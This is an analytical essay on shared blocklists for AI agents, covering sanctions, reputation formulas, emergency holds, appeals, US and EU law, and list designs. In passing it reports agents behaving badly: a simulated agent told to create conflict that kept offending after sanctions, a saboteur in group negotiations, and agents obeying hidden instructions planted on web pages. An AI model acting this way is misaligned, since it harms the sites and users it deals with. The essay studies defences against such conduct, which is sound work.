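This works only if subscribers respond to each entry as the list keeper specifies and don't treat every entry as a ban. AI gatekeepers may need explicit instructions to do this. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate repeatedly in groups of five, with one member secretly trying to prevent a deal. The models that kept trust scores identified the saboteur within a few games. The scores raised the rate of agreement by up to 23 percentage points, but only when the models had guidance on how to use them.

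*Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a similar ladder of warnings, rate limits, suspensions and bans for agents that contribute to a shared knowledge base. The ladder should deter operators who pay attention, and its restrictions limit the damage when an operator doesn't respond.

One simulation suggests that punishing an agent may achieve little unless its operator acts. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) put AI agents in a simulated society. In one study, a single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. The worst offender's profile included instructions to create conflict, and it treated each report against it as more conflict. Because one agent dominated the results, they can't show how agents usually respond, but they support sending warnings to the operator, who can change the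 instructions.

Ye and Steinhardt, whose simulations removed offenders outright, suggest that throttling or temporary suspension could make false positives less harmful but would also weaken agents' incentive to behave.

Some responses short of a ban can do more harm than refusing an agent access. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore describe tools that Cloudflare has planned for website owners. One puts legitimate agents in a queue when a site is busy, which is a sensible rate limit. Another randomly blocks, challenges or admits suspected bots, so that their developers can't easily work out the site's defences. A third feeds bots fake content, such as false prices. A wrongly flagged shopping agent might pass those prices to a user who relies on them and never finds out they are false. Deceiving an agent should therefore require stronger evidence than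 blocking it, and a shared listing should never trigger deception automatically.

### Emergency holds

When an agent is trying stolen passwords on one shop after another, the attack may be over before a second report arrives. Suppose the attack would do 90 units of harm in two days, and excluding an innocent operator for those two days would do 10. A two-day hold is then justified if the chance of guilt is above 10%, so a single flag that implies a 32% chance is enough.

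The low threshold is justified only because the exclusion is short, so the hold should have a set end time and lapse unless the list keeper confirms the report. If staff had to lift each hold, some would outlast their purpose, as FBI watchlist entries did. The list keeper should also refuse to extend a hold on the first reporter's word alone. Otherwise, 15 holds in a row could exclude an agent for a month without anyone meeting the standard for a full listing.

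*Deliberative Curation* lets an agent's operator start a quarantine by declaring the agent faulty. If nobody repairs the agent in time, it then faces the ordinary sanctions. That is reasonable when the operator has admitted the fault, but an outsider's unconfirmed accusation should lapse instead.

### How long a listing stays justified

A full listing makes sense only while the chance of further harm stays above the threshold. Suppose that chance starts at 98% and halves every 60 days as operators repair or abandon their agents. With the 69% threshold, the listing should end after about 30 days. If the misconduct would cost each shop 99 instead of 9, the threshold falls to 17% and the listing can last about 150 days.

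At the 69% threshold, a five-year term like those on MATCH and ChexSystems would be justified only if the chance that a listed agent still misbehaves took about ten years to halve. There are no good figures on how quickly misbehaving agents change, so a list keeper should probably begin with short terms and record how many agents misbehave again after their listings expire.

An alternative to a fixed end date is a score that changes gradually. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula that many later systems have adapted. If an agent has r good reports and s bad ones, its score is

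(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

An agent with no reports scores 0.5, and one bad report lowers this to 0.33. The score estimates the share of the agent's future dealings that will go well, assuming every possible share was equally likely before any reports arrived.

The basic formula also assumes that an agent's chance of behaving well never changes, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out. Jøsang and Ismail relax this assumption by adding a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. Before adding each new report, the system multiplies the old totals for r and s by λ. At λ = 1, old reports keep their full weight, and at λ = 0, only the latest report counts.

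The table shows an agent that gets one bad report and then behaves well. Each gap is the difference between this agent and one with the same number of good visits but no bad reports.

| Good visits since the bad report | Score, λ = 1 | Gap, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 0.9 | Gap, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.167 | 0.33 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.107 | 0.76 | 0.074 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.042 | 0.90 | 0.010 |
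| 50 | 0.96 | 0.019 | 0.92 | Under 0.001 |

With λ = 0.9, the bad report has almost no effect after 50 good visits. But the system also discounts older good conduct, so no agent can score above about 0.92.

Forgetting also helps catch an agent that builds a good record and then starts cheating. After 100 good reports followed by 10 bad ones, the agent scores 0.90 if the system forgets nothing, but only 0.37 with λ = 0.9.

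*SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a system for agents that share a memory, instead gives later signals less weight. Every agent starts with a score of 1.0 and loses the right to change the memory if its score falls below 0.3. Under the system's formula, a new agent would lose that right after 27 pieces of flagged content in a row, while an agent with 1,000 earlier signals and a score of 1.0 would lose it after about 290. This prevents a short run of flagged content from ruining a long record, but a trusted agent that turns malicious can do far more damage before it loses that right.

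### Why a blocked agent needs a trial

The forgetting factor takes effect only when new reports arrive. If every site refuses the travel firm's agent after one bad report, the agent can't get any good reports, and its score stays at 0.33 forever.

Scores can fade with time instead. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service where agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. Cairn adapts the beta formula so that the weight of each rating halves every three days. It also pulls scores based on little evidence towards 0.5. The worst possible rating therefore lowers an unknown agent's score only to 0.458, and the score rises to 0.486 after three days without new ratings.

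Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations with several kinds of dishonest agent. When agents chose partners at random, the system identified persistent liars almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00. (F1 combines the share of offenders caught with the share of accusations that are correct.) When agents favoured partners with better scores, F1 was 0.94. But when they dealt only with partners above a fixed score and level of confidence, F1 fell to 0.07, because low-rated agents got no more work and therefore no new ratings. In the simulation this let liars go undetected, but the same lack of evidence would also stop an innocent agent from showing that its low rating was wrong.

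Fading alone can let bad agents return. Some simulated agents behaved well at first and then turned bad. The system caught 95% of them within the simulated period, after which they got little work. As the evidence against them faded, other agents began using them again and the system had to catch them again, which on a real list would mean new victims each time.

A trial would let the agent back in on terms that limit the harm it could do. The travel firm's agent might make a few small, prepaid bookings, or deal with a decoy shop that the list keeper runs. Each subscriber would rather let another site take the risk, so the list keeper could assign trials to subscribers in turn and cover any losses from a deposit made by the operator.

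A short trial gives little evidence that an agent is reliable. For high-stakes decisions, *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate. An agent that succeeds ten times out of ten gets only 0.72, and it would need 73 straight successes to reach 0.95. Sites should therefore raise the agent's limits in stages.

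### When the agent has changed

An old record may be a poor guide to an agent whose model, instructions or operator has changed. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, proposes that agents publish tested claims about their abilities, each with an expiry date. If the model behind an agent changes, the earlier evidence expires and the agent needs new evidence. A caller could test the agent on a task with a known answer before trusting it with real work. Mittal's simulation illustrates the economic argument with made-up reliability figures and no language models.

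Offenders on a blocklist could exploit Mittal's rule by claiming to have a new version. Suppose 200 listed operators all say they have fixed their agents, but only 20 have. The claims alone don't help identify the repaired agents, because every operator makes them. Suppose the list keeper then runs a test that 95% of the repaired agents pass, along with 10% of the unrepaired ones. That lets through 19 repaired agents and 18 unrepaired ones. An agent that passes still has about an even chance of being a risk, which is too low for a full listing in the earlier example but high enough for a rate limit.

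When an agent's model changes, the agent should lose a good record immediately but keep a bad one until it passes a test. The penalty for announcing a change has to be small, such as lower limits until the next test, or operators will hide their updates. Frequent tests would also burden small firms whose AI supplier often updates the model.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a trust score for agents' add-on skills. By default, the score halves about every 69 days without an update, on the grounds that neglected software becomes riskier. Each update triggers a recalculation from current data, so a bad skill doesn't automatically get a clean record, but even a trivial update would restart the decay.

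The cause of the misconduct determines what a change to the agent proves. The worst offender in *Guardrails Between Agents* had instructions to create conflict, so giving the same instructions to a new model might change nothing. The travel firm kept its model but capped the number of seats the agent could hold. That makes another mass hold unlikely, but the agent may still obey hidden instructions to do something else. A test should therefore include a page with harmless hidden instructions as well as a request for too many seats.

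If another company really buys the booking agent, the old record should count for less once the agent passes a test. The list keeper should check that the new owner isn't the old one under another name, and the seller's own record should stay with the seller.

### Should a record follow an agent into other kinds of work?

A record can also mislead when an agent takes on a different kind of work. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate "reputation card" for each kind of task that gives more weight to recent and thoroughly checked results. In the paper's example, a security audit goes to an agent with 30 past audits rather than one with 500 debugging jobs, because experts had reviewed those audits. The proposal is conceptual and includes no tests.

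*Deterministic Conflict Resolution* is stricter. An agent starts at a neutral trust level in every new field, whatever it has done elsewhere, and its level in each field moves halfway back to neutral every 30 days.

Completely separate records for each kind of task make sense when the problem is competence, but not when it is dishonesty. Holding too many concert seats is little evidence of whether an agent can compare hotel prices, so the booking agent's listing should apply only to reservations. An agent whose operator told it to try stolen passwords on a hotel site shouldn't start with a clean record at a bank.

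## What appeal should a listed party get, and what does the law require?

Trials and expiry dates help an agent that has changed, but an operator whose agent never did what the listing describes needs someone to re-examine the accusation. Such appeals already take place on a large scale in the EU under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms, and the results show which parts of an appeal tend to fail.

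### Notice and reasons

If the list keeper doesn't notify an operator that its agent has been listed, the operator finds out from lost business. The travel firm could spend days looking for a fault in its own software while 20 sites refuse its agent. The list keeper can easily email an operator that registered a contact address with its signing key. It can't email the unknown owner of an unsigned agent, so it also needs a public page where anyone can look up a key or network address.

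Notice is of little use without reasons, because an operator told only "policy violation" can't tell whether the accusation is false or what to fix. For the booking agent, one sentence giving the date and the number of unpaid holds would be enough.

Giving reasons can also reduce the number of hopeless appeals. Eder, Russo and colleagues argue in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that a well-reasoned decision helps people judge whether to take a case further. Writing the reasons does take the reporter some extra work.

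### Evidence and a deadline

The DSA lets people in the EU take a platform's decision to a certified out-of-court dispute body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, handles complaints about six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. It asks the platform for the disputed post, or for the last post before an account suspension, and checks the decision against the platform's own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, it may rule in the user's favour by default.

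Platforms often don't supply the evidence this procedure needs. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026 were defaults. The problem was worst for suspended accounts, where the centre received the evidence and ruled in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes. Some platforms said they couldn't find the content, and others sent only the user's profile text. Since the centre's decisions aren't binding, a user who wins by default may still not get the account back.

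A list keeper can avoid this by requiring evidence when a site files its report, and publishing nothing without it. The operator should see the records of its own agent's conduct, while a reviewer can examine anything more sensitive in private. These records may reveal what a user was buying, so the keeper has to restrict access to them and delete them once they are no longer needed.

An appeal also has to be decided before the listing ends. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, but in the earlier example a full listing was justified for only about 30. A week would be a more sensible limit, and a list keeper that misses it should suspend the listing until it reaches a decision. The list keeper would need enough staff for busy weeks, and offenders might try to cause delays by appealing all at once. A two-day emergency hold ends automatically, which protects the operator better than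 an appeal could.

### Who decides, and who pays

A reporter that decides the appeal itself, as a bank in effect does on the MATCH list, has little reason to admit a mistake. But asking it to look again is an easy first step. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, sends the platform the user's explanation before ruling. According to Eder and colleagues, two of whom work there, platforms backed down at that stage in 35.8% of completed cases. The share was above half at one platform and around 2% at another, so this step can't replace an outside decision.

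If the reporter stands by its account, the case should go to someone who works for neither the reporter nor the list keeper. Suppose operators appeal 300 of a list's 1,000 listings in a year, and an outside reviewer charges $200 a case. Reviewing all 300 would cost $60,000, or $120 a year for each of 500 subscribers.

The DSA requires dispute bodies to be "impartial and independent" and free or nearly free for users, as the head of Appeals Centre Europe explains (Hughes, 2026, *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*). Platforms cover the costs, but users choose which certified body hears their case, so a body that often sides with users may attract more paid work. A list keeper could remove that incentive by assigning cases at random and paying the same fee whatever the outcome.

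### Correction and compensation

Winning an appeal doesn't help an agent if sites go on refusing it. User Rights found that platforms ended up handling disputed content in line with its recommendations 64.9% of the time, Eder and colleagues report. The rate approached 90% at TikTok but was around 13% at Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok and less than 7% of the time at Meta.

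A blocklist's subscribers should agree in advance to apply corrections and to confirm that they have done so. The drawback is that every subscriber must register with the list keeper, which rules out anonymous downloads.

Compensation is harder to get right. Without it, the operator bears the whole loss from someone else's mistake, and careless reporters lose very little. But a small site will stop reporting if an honest mistake could cost it thousands of dollars. If 50 of the 1,000 listings were wrong and each error cost an operator $2,000, full compensation would be $100,000 a year, more than the cost of outside review.

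A shared fund could compensate the operator for provable losses, up to a cap, and recover the money only from reporters who lied or ignored obvious evidence. The outside reviewer should decide these claims too, because a list keeper that has to pay for its errors has a reason not to find them.

### Who may appeal, and what if software files the appeals?

The operator should always be able to appeal, since it has the agent's logs and can fix the fault. A user needs the same right if a listing names the user's account, and otherwise should be able to add evidence to the operator's case. The developer should have a right to appeal when the listing attributes the fault to a model version. A reporter may have good grounds to challenge a refusal to list. When users told Appeals Centre Europe that a platform had wrongly left harmful content up, the centre agreed in 63% of the cases it could review.

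Existing appeal systems often fail people whose accounts have been hijacked. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't take disputes about hacked accounts. Hungary's dispute body rejected cases in which a platform had suspended a hacked account, saying there was no separate decision to challenge. Anthropic's appeal form opens only for someone logged in to the banned account, according to its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, so an owner can't use it if an attacker has changed the password. A blocklist should accept other proof of ownership, such as control of the operator's website. It should also let the operator admit the agent's conduct but argue that hidden instructions caused it.

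Limiting each listing to one open case keeps software-written appeals manageable. When many appellants blame the same detector, the list keeper can test it and decide their appeals together. Under the DSA, platforms must, after a warning, suspend the handling of complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. Platforms must consider how many unfounded complaints the person has filed, what proportion of their complaints were unfounded, and their apparent intent. A list keeper could apply the same rule to an operator whose software contests every listing without new evidence.

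### What do published appeal figures show?

Anthropic publishes counts of the accounts it bans from its own products. The latest figures come from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Figures for the previous half-year come from the January edition and from the campaign site No AI Lockout, which reproduces Anthropic's appeal numbers.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
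| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or banned a different mix of people, but we can't tell which from the totals.

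They can't show how many bans were wrong either. If every reversal was right and nobody else had a good case, 42,000 of the bans in 2026 were mistakes. If people who never appealed were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the number would be about 1.2 million. Many who didn't appeal may have been spammers who opened another account, while others may have given up or not known they could appeal.

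A reversal rate can be a misleading measure of how many entries on a list are wrong. Suppose two lists each have 1,000 entries, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly. The first list has 20 wrong entries, and 16 of those parties appeal, along with four real offenders. The reversal rate is 80%, though only 2% of the entries are wrong. The second list has 200 wrong entries, and 40 of those parties appeal, along with 360 offenders whose software appeals automatically. The reversal rate is only 10%, though 20% of the entries are wrong.

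Users in the EU have contested 165 million decisions directly with platforms, which reversed about 30% of them (Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*). HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, succeeded with 24% of its complaints in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025, according to a parliamentary question by Arimont (2026), in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. These rates come from different people complaining about different things, so none of them is the platforms' error rate.

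Outside reviewers reverse more decisions. Where Appeals Centre Europe could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Including default decisions would raise that to 88%, but a default means only that the platform sent no evidence. For suspended accounts, the closest match to a blocklist entry, the reversal rate was 35%. That last figure comes from a small and possibly skewed sample, because platforms may be more willing to send evidence when it supports them.

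To estimate its error rate, a list keeper would have to review a random sample of listings, whether or not anyone had appealed them. If 10 out of 200 were wrong, the rate for the whole list would probably be between 3% and 9%.

### Does US credit law cover a list of agents?

The Fair Credit Reporting Act defines a consumer as an individual. Neither an AI agent nor a company is an individual, so the Act gives the travel firm no right to an investigation or a correction.

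The Act might, however, apply to a list of users. It covers organisations that regularly gather information about individuals and supply it to others for certain decisions, including whether to go ahead with a transaction the individual started. A bank or shop that refused a named person because of a shared list might be using a consumer report. If so, it would have to tell the person about the refusal and name the list keeper, which would have to investigate disputes.

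It is harder to tell whether the Act covers records about personal agents. If each user's agent has its own signing key, a record of how that key was used is in effect a record of one person's conduct, and a court could reasonably apply the Act to it. If thousands of customers share a key, its record reveals very little about any one of them.

### Can an operator sue over a false listing?

Companies can sue for defamation, one of the few US remedies open to a small firm. The operator has to show that somebody published a false statement of fact about it and was at least careless. An accurate statement that the booking agent held 340 seats without paying isn't defamatory, but the label "ticket tout" might be, because it implies a motive the travel firm didn't have.

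The Supreme Court dealt with a similar mistake in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985). A credit reporting agency had told five subscribers that a Vermont building contractor was bankrupt, when it was one of the contractor's former employees who had filed for bankruptcy. The agency sent a correction about a week later but refused to tell the contractor who the subscribers were. The court upheld an award of $350,000, most of it punitive.

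Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act limits such claims online. An online service generally isn't liable for information someone else provided. A list keeper that publishes a site's report in the site's own words may therefore be protected, though the site remains liable for what it wrote. The protection doesn't cover accusations the list keeper writes itself.

The best-known lawsuit against a blocklist ended without any court deciding whether the listed company was a spammer. In *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project*, an Illinois email marketer sued Spamhaus, then based in Britain, for listing it as one. Spamhaus stopped defending the case, and in 2006 the court awarded e360 more than $11.7 million by default. An appeals court let the finding of liability stand but told the lower court to reconsider the damages. e360 then failed to prove its losses properly, and in 2011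 the appeals court cut the award to three dollars. Records of bookings before and after a listing would help an operator win more than a token award.

### Immunity for blocking software

Another part of section 230 protects companies that supply tools for blocking material they or their users consider objectionable. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that it protected an antivirus firm that had blocked another company's adware.

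The same court limited this immunity in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019). Malwarebytes had begun flagging programs from its competitor Enigma as "potentially unwanted". Enigma said Malwarebytes did this to take its customers. The court ruled that the immunity doesn't cover blocking a rival for anticompetitive reasons. One judge dissented, arguing that the statute's wording gave no basis for this exception. When the case returned in 2023, the court held that calling a competitor's software "malicious" or a "threat" could be a factual claim and so grounds for a false advertising suit.

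A list could face similar claims if retailers with their own shopping agents use it to report other companies' agents. The immunity also might not apply at all, because the statute protects restrictions on access to "material", such as spam or malware. An agent that tries to reserve seats isn't obviously offering anyone material.

### When does a shared list become a boycott?

US antitrust law forbids some agreements among competitors to refuse to deal with someone. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) concerned a buying cooperative that expelled an office-supplies dealer without an explanation or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the lack of a hearing didn't by itself make the expulsion illegal. The Court would condemn the expulsion automatically only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something that members needed to compete. Otherwise, judges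 have to weigh the actual effects on competition.

Antitrust law doesn't generally require a blocklist to offer appeals, but the antitrust risk grows as more sites use the list. If nearly every large ticket site used the same list, an agent company couldn't compete while it was listed.

Sharing information is legally safer than agreeing on how to act on it. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court let cement makers exchange information that helped them detect buyers who were cheating them. A list whose subscribers each decide how to respond fits that precedent better than one that requires them all to refuse a listed agent. A good list also needs to require subscribers to apply corrections, which limits their freedom to decide. But a duty to delete a withdrawn accusation should cause little trouble as long as each site remains free to refuse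 the agent for its own reasons.

### May a site refuse an agent on its own?

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading US case on a site's power to keep agents out. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a logged-in customer. Amazon told Perplexity before the browser's release that Perplexity's agents weren't welcome. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, Amazon won a court order keeping the assistant out of its customers' accounts.

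The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on August 4. The federal law applies to whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without permission, and the court concluded that the customer was accessing Amazon with the help of a tool. Comet runs on the customer's machine. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but it is the customer's browser that contacts Amazon (Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of ordinary people who use such tools.

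The judges kept the ruling narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). An agent that contacts a site from its operator's servers, as a travel firm's booking agent probably would, might be treated differently. According to a footnote, Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray note that claims for breach of contract, interference with property and unfair competition remain possible.

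On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On September 10, the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint in which it relies on contract law, as it did when it blocked Muse, and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

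The ruling took away one legal claim against agent companies, but it didn't order Amazon to serve their agents. A site can generally still reject an agent's login or limit its requests, and a subscriber to a shared list could do the same. The ruling leaves users more exposed to legal claims. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether sites might now sue the users themselves.

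### EU law on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people, including sole traders, but not companies as such. Article 22 restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When the article allows such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, the person can ask for a human to step in, and can also give their side and contest the result.

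In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if a bank "draws strongly" on that score. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had scored a woman whose bank then refused her a loan. Without this ruling, the law would have left a gap, since the bank often can't explain the score and the bureau could say that it had decided nothing. The court rejected an argument similar to one a list keeper might make, that it only supplies information and each site makes its own decision.

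By the same reasoning, automatically listing a person could count as a decision by the list keeper if sites routinely refuse anyone on the list. Article 22 wouldn't apply if a human genuinely assessed each report first, but having a clerk approve everything the software suggested wouldn't be enough.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court must see the material and weigh the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. A blocklist could meet this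 standard with a sentence such as "four holds would not have triggered this listing".

The GDPR also requires anyone who corrects or deletes personal data to tell everyone who received the data about the change, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A person can demand to know who those recipients are, which the Vermont contractor couldn't find out.

Some of these rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Its version of Article 22 would let a company rely on an automated decision to conclude a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. List keepers should check the wording in force before relying on either court ruling.

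### What does the Digital Services Act add?

Unlike the GDPR, the DSA protects companies as well as people. A service that hosts users' content must give reasons when it removes a post or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. Online platforms must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and can't decide them by software alone. The Act already applies to parts of AI companies' services. For example, Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers measures including action against users' accounts.

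The travel firm would probably get little from the Act. A ticket seller or hotel that sells only its own goods or services isn't an online platform under the Act. Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are mostly exempt from the complaint rules. Seat holds also aren't much like posts. Above all, the travel firm isn't a customer of the list keeper, so the list keeper probably doesn't have to give the firm reasons or a complaint procedure.

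### What can a six-person firm rely on?

As a company, the travel firm falls outside the main data-protection and credit-reporting rights. It can only sue, which may cost more than the business it lost. It would probably have no claim if the listing were accurate but unfair, for instance because it stayed up after the firm had fixed the agent.

Lawmakers have sometimes treated small firms better. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit to a business with revenue of $1 million or less must give its reasons or tell the business that it can ask for them. A 2019 EU regulation requires online marketplaces to give firms that sell through them reasons for a suspension and a way to complain. It doesn't cover the travel firm, whose agent was buying, and the Digital Omnibus proposed repealing it.

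A list keeper can give listed parties the right to notice, evidence, outside review and correction without new legislation. It can write these rights into its contracts with reporters and subscribers, and state there that listed parties may enforce them. A small operator could then enforce a site's promise about corrections without proving defamation or a boycott.

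## Which ways of building a list let errors be undone?

To correct an error in a shared blocklist, someone has to find the wrong entry, change it and get the change to every site that acted on the original. The five designs compared here differ in how easy they make this, how easily a real offender can return and how much they reveal about users.

### A central bureau

In the simplest design, one organisation collects everyone's reports:

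1. A site sends the bureau a report with its evidence.
2. The bureau adds the report to its file on the agent or operator, and turns the file into a verdict or a score.
3. When the agent visits a subscriber, the subscriber looks it up. It follows the verdict or compares the score with its own cut-off.
4. If the bureau accepts an appeal, it changes the file, and subscribers get the new answer at their next lookup.

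If sites query the bureau each time, as mail servers do with email blocklists, a single change reaches all of them. The bureau can also log which sites looked up an agent and send them a correction. But the log shows which sites each agent visits, and for a personal agent that is close to a record of one person's browsing.

The drawback is that one mistake affects every subscriber, and the operator has nobody else to turn to.

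Scores are harder to repair than verdicts. Under the beta formula described earlier, an agent with eight good reports and two bad ones scores 0.75, and so does an agent with two good reports and no bad ones. If one of the first agent's bad reports turns out to be false, its score should rise to 0.82. The bureau has to keep the reports to make that correction, because it can't calculate the new score from the 0.75 alone.

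### Lists that each site chooses to follow

Instead of relying on a bureau, anyone could publish a list and each site could decide whose to follow. Vouch, a tool for open-source software projects, works this way. Its developer built it because AI tools let people submit plausible-looking but very poor code. According to mitchellh (2026), in *Vouch*, a project can use it like this:

1. A maintainer vouches for a contributor, or denounces them, by posting a comment or typing a command.
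2. The software records this in a text file. Each line holds one username, with a minus sign in front if the project has denounced that person, and sometimes a few words of explanation.
3. When someone submits code, the software checks the file. The project can automatically close submissions from everyone it hasn't vouched for, or only from people it has denounced.
4. The project can also have Vouch read other projects' files and adopt their decisions.

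The system was experimental in February 2026, when a project called Ghostty was using it.

A wrong denunciation reaches only the projects that follow the one that made it. If they reread the original file, deleting the line there undoes the mistake. But a maintainer who sees the denunciation and types it into another project's file creates a new entry with no link to the old one. The format has no field for the accuser, the date or an expiry. A project's version history will usually show who changed the file and when, but that history isn't copied with the line. The explanation may not help the accused much either, since the example in the documentation is "Submitted AI slop".

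Bluesky, a social network, has a more careful version. Anyone can run a labelling service that attaches labels such as "spam" to accounts or posts. Users choose which services to follow and whether each label hides a post, adds a warning or does nothing, though Bluesky's own app always applies the company's labels too. Each label is a signed record of who issued it, when they issued it and what it applies to. It can have an expiry date and can apply to just one version of a post. To withdraw a label, the service issues it again with a mark that cancels the original. A user who disagrees with a label can appeal to the service that issued it.

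If labelling services covered agents, a hotel site could follow several of them and treat an "unpaid holds" label as a reason to limit an agent rather than refuse it. But a Bluesky label has no field for evidence or for showing that one service is only repeating another's claim. If nearly every site followed the same popular service, that service's mistakes would spread as far as a bureau's.

### Revocation by the issuer

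Sites can also leave the decision to the body that issued the agent's credential, which might be the company that hosts the agent or a separate certificate provider:

1. The issuer checks the operator and gives its agent a signed credential.
2. The agent shows the credential to each site. The site verifies the signature and checks that the credential is still valid.
3. A site that suffers harm complains to the issuer.
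4. If the issuer agrees, it revokes the credential, and every site that requires one refuses the agent.

Bitstring Status List, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, lets a site check the status of an agent's credential without revealing to the issuer which agent it is checking. The issuer publishes a string of at least 131,072 ones and zeros, with one position per credential. The site downloads the whole string and reads the position it needs. If sites instead asked the issuer about each visit, the issuer would learn where every agent goes.

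The standard also separates suspension, which an issuer can reverse, from revocation, which it can't. An issuer should therefore suspend an accused agent's credential first and revoke it only after the operator has had a chance to appeal.

In this design, the operator is the issuer's customer, so the issuer knows whom to notify. Sites have to keep checking the status, so they pick up corrections without anyone having to contact them. But the status is only a one or a zero, so a site can't tell fraud from an unpaid bill. The issuer also earns money from the operator, so it may be slow to act. An offender can look for a laxer issuer, and if sites respond by rejecting everything that issuer has signed, its honest customers lose access too.

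### Anonymous credentials

All the designs so far depend on recognising the accused party. Anonymous credentials would let a site limit or block one user of an agent platform without learning who the user is or following them from site to site. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how this could work for agents, beginning with an existing standard called Privacy Pass:

1. The user logs in to the AI platform, which confirms that they may have, say, 100 tokens an hour.
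2. For each token, the user's software picks a random string, disguises it mathematically and sends it to an issuer. The issuer signs it without seeing the original string.
3. The software removes the disguise, which leaves the original string with a valid signature.
4. The agent spends one token per request. The site checks the signature and makes sure that it hasn't seen the string before.

The issuer never saw the string, so it can't connect a spent token to a user. Nobody can cancel a misbehaving user's remaining tokens either, because nobody knows which ones they are. An agent that attacks a site with its first token can still spend the other 99. The issuer could replace its signing key, but that would cancel everyone else's tokens too.

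The IETF was discussing two possible successors in October 2025. One is the Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), which allows its user a set number of visits to each site. Sites can't link the visits, and the agent can make several at once. In Cloudflare's tests, a server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue an ARC credential good for 1,000 uses, against 99 milliseconds for 1,000 comparable single-use tokens. But an ARC credential can't be revoked either.

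Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) hold a hidden balance. On each visit, the agent proves that it has enough credit without showing how much, because a site that could see the balance could give one user an unusual number and recognise them by it later. The site then deducts a charge and issues a new credential for the rest. It can charge more for suspicious requests, or block the user by withholding the new credential. The agent has to wait for each new credential before making its next request.

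Cloudflare suggests two ways to combine these tools:

- Each ARC visit also uses up a Privacy Pass token, and each accepted visit earns the token needed for the next. A site that withholds the token ends the credential at every site, on the strength of a single request. Cloudflare suspects that this will be too broad in some cases, since a request that breaks one site's rules may be fine at another.
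- An ARC credential admits the agent once to each site, which then issues its own ACT credits. A site that stops issuing credits blocks the agent only on that site.

A site's mistake does far less damage under the second combination, but it is still awkward to undo. The site doesn't know whose credential it ended, so it can't contact the user or restore their access. Unless somebody designs a way to reclaim a lost credential, the user will have to wait for the issuer to grant a new one.

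ARC and ACT also require the site and the issuer to share a secret key, so a credential from Cloudflare would work only on sites that use Cloudflare. Cloudflare would benefit from this restriction. Versions without it are possible but take more computing time.

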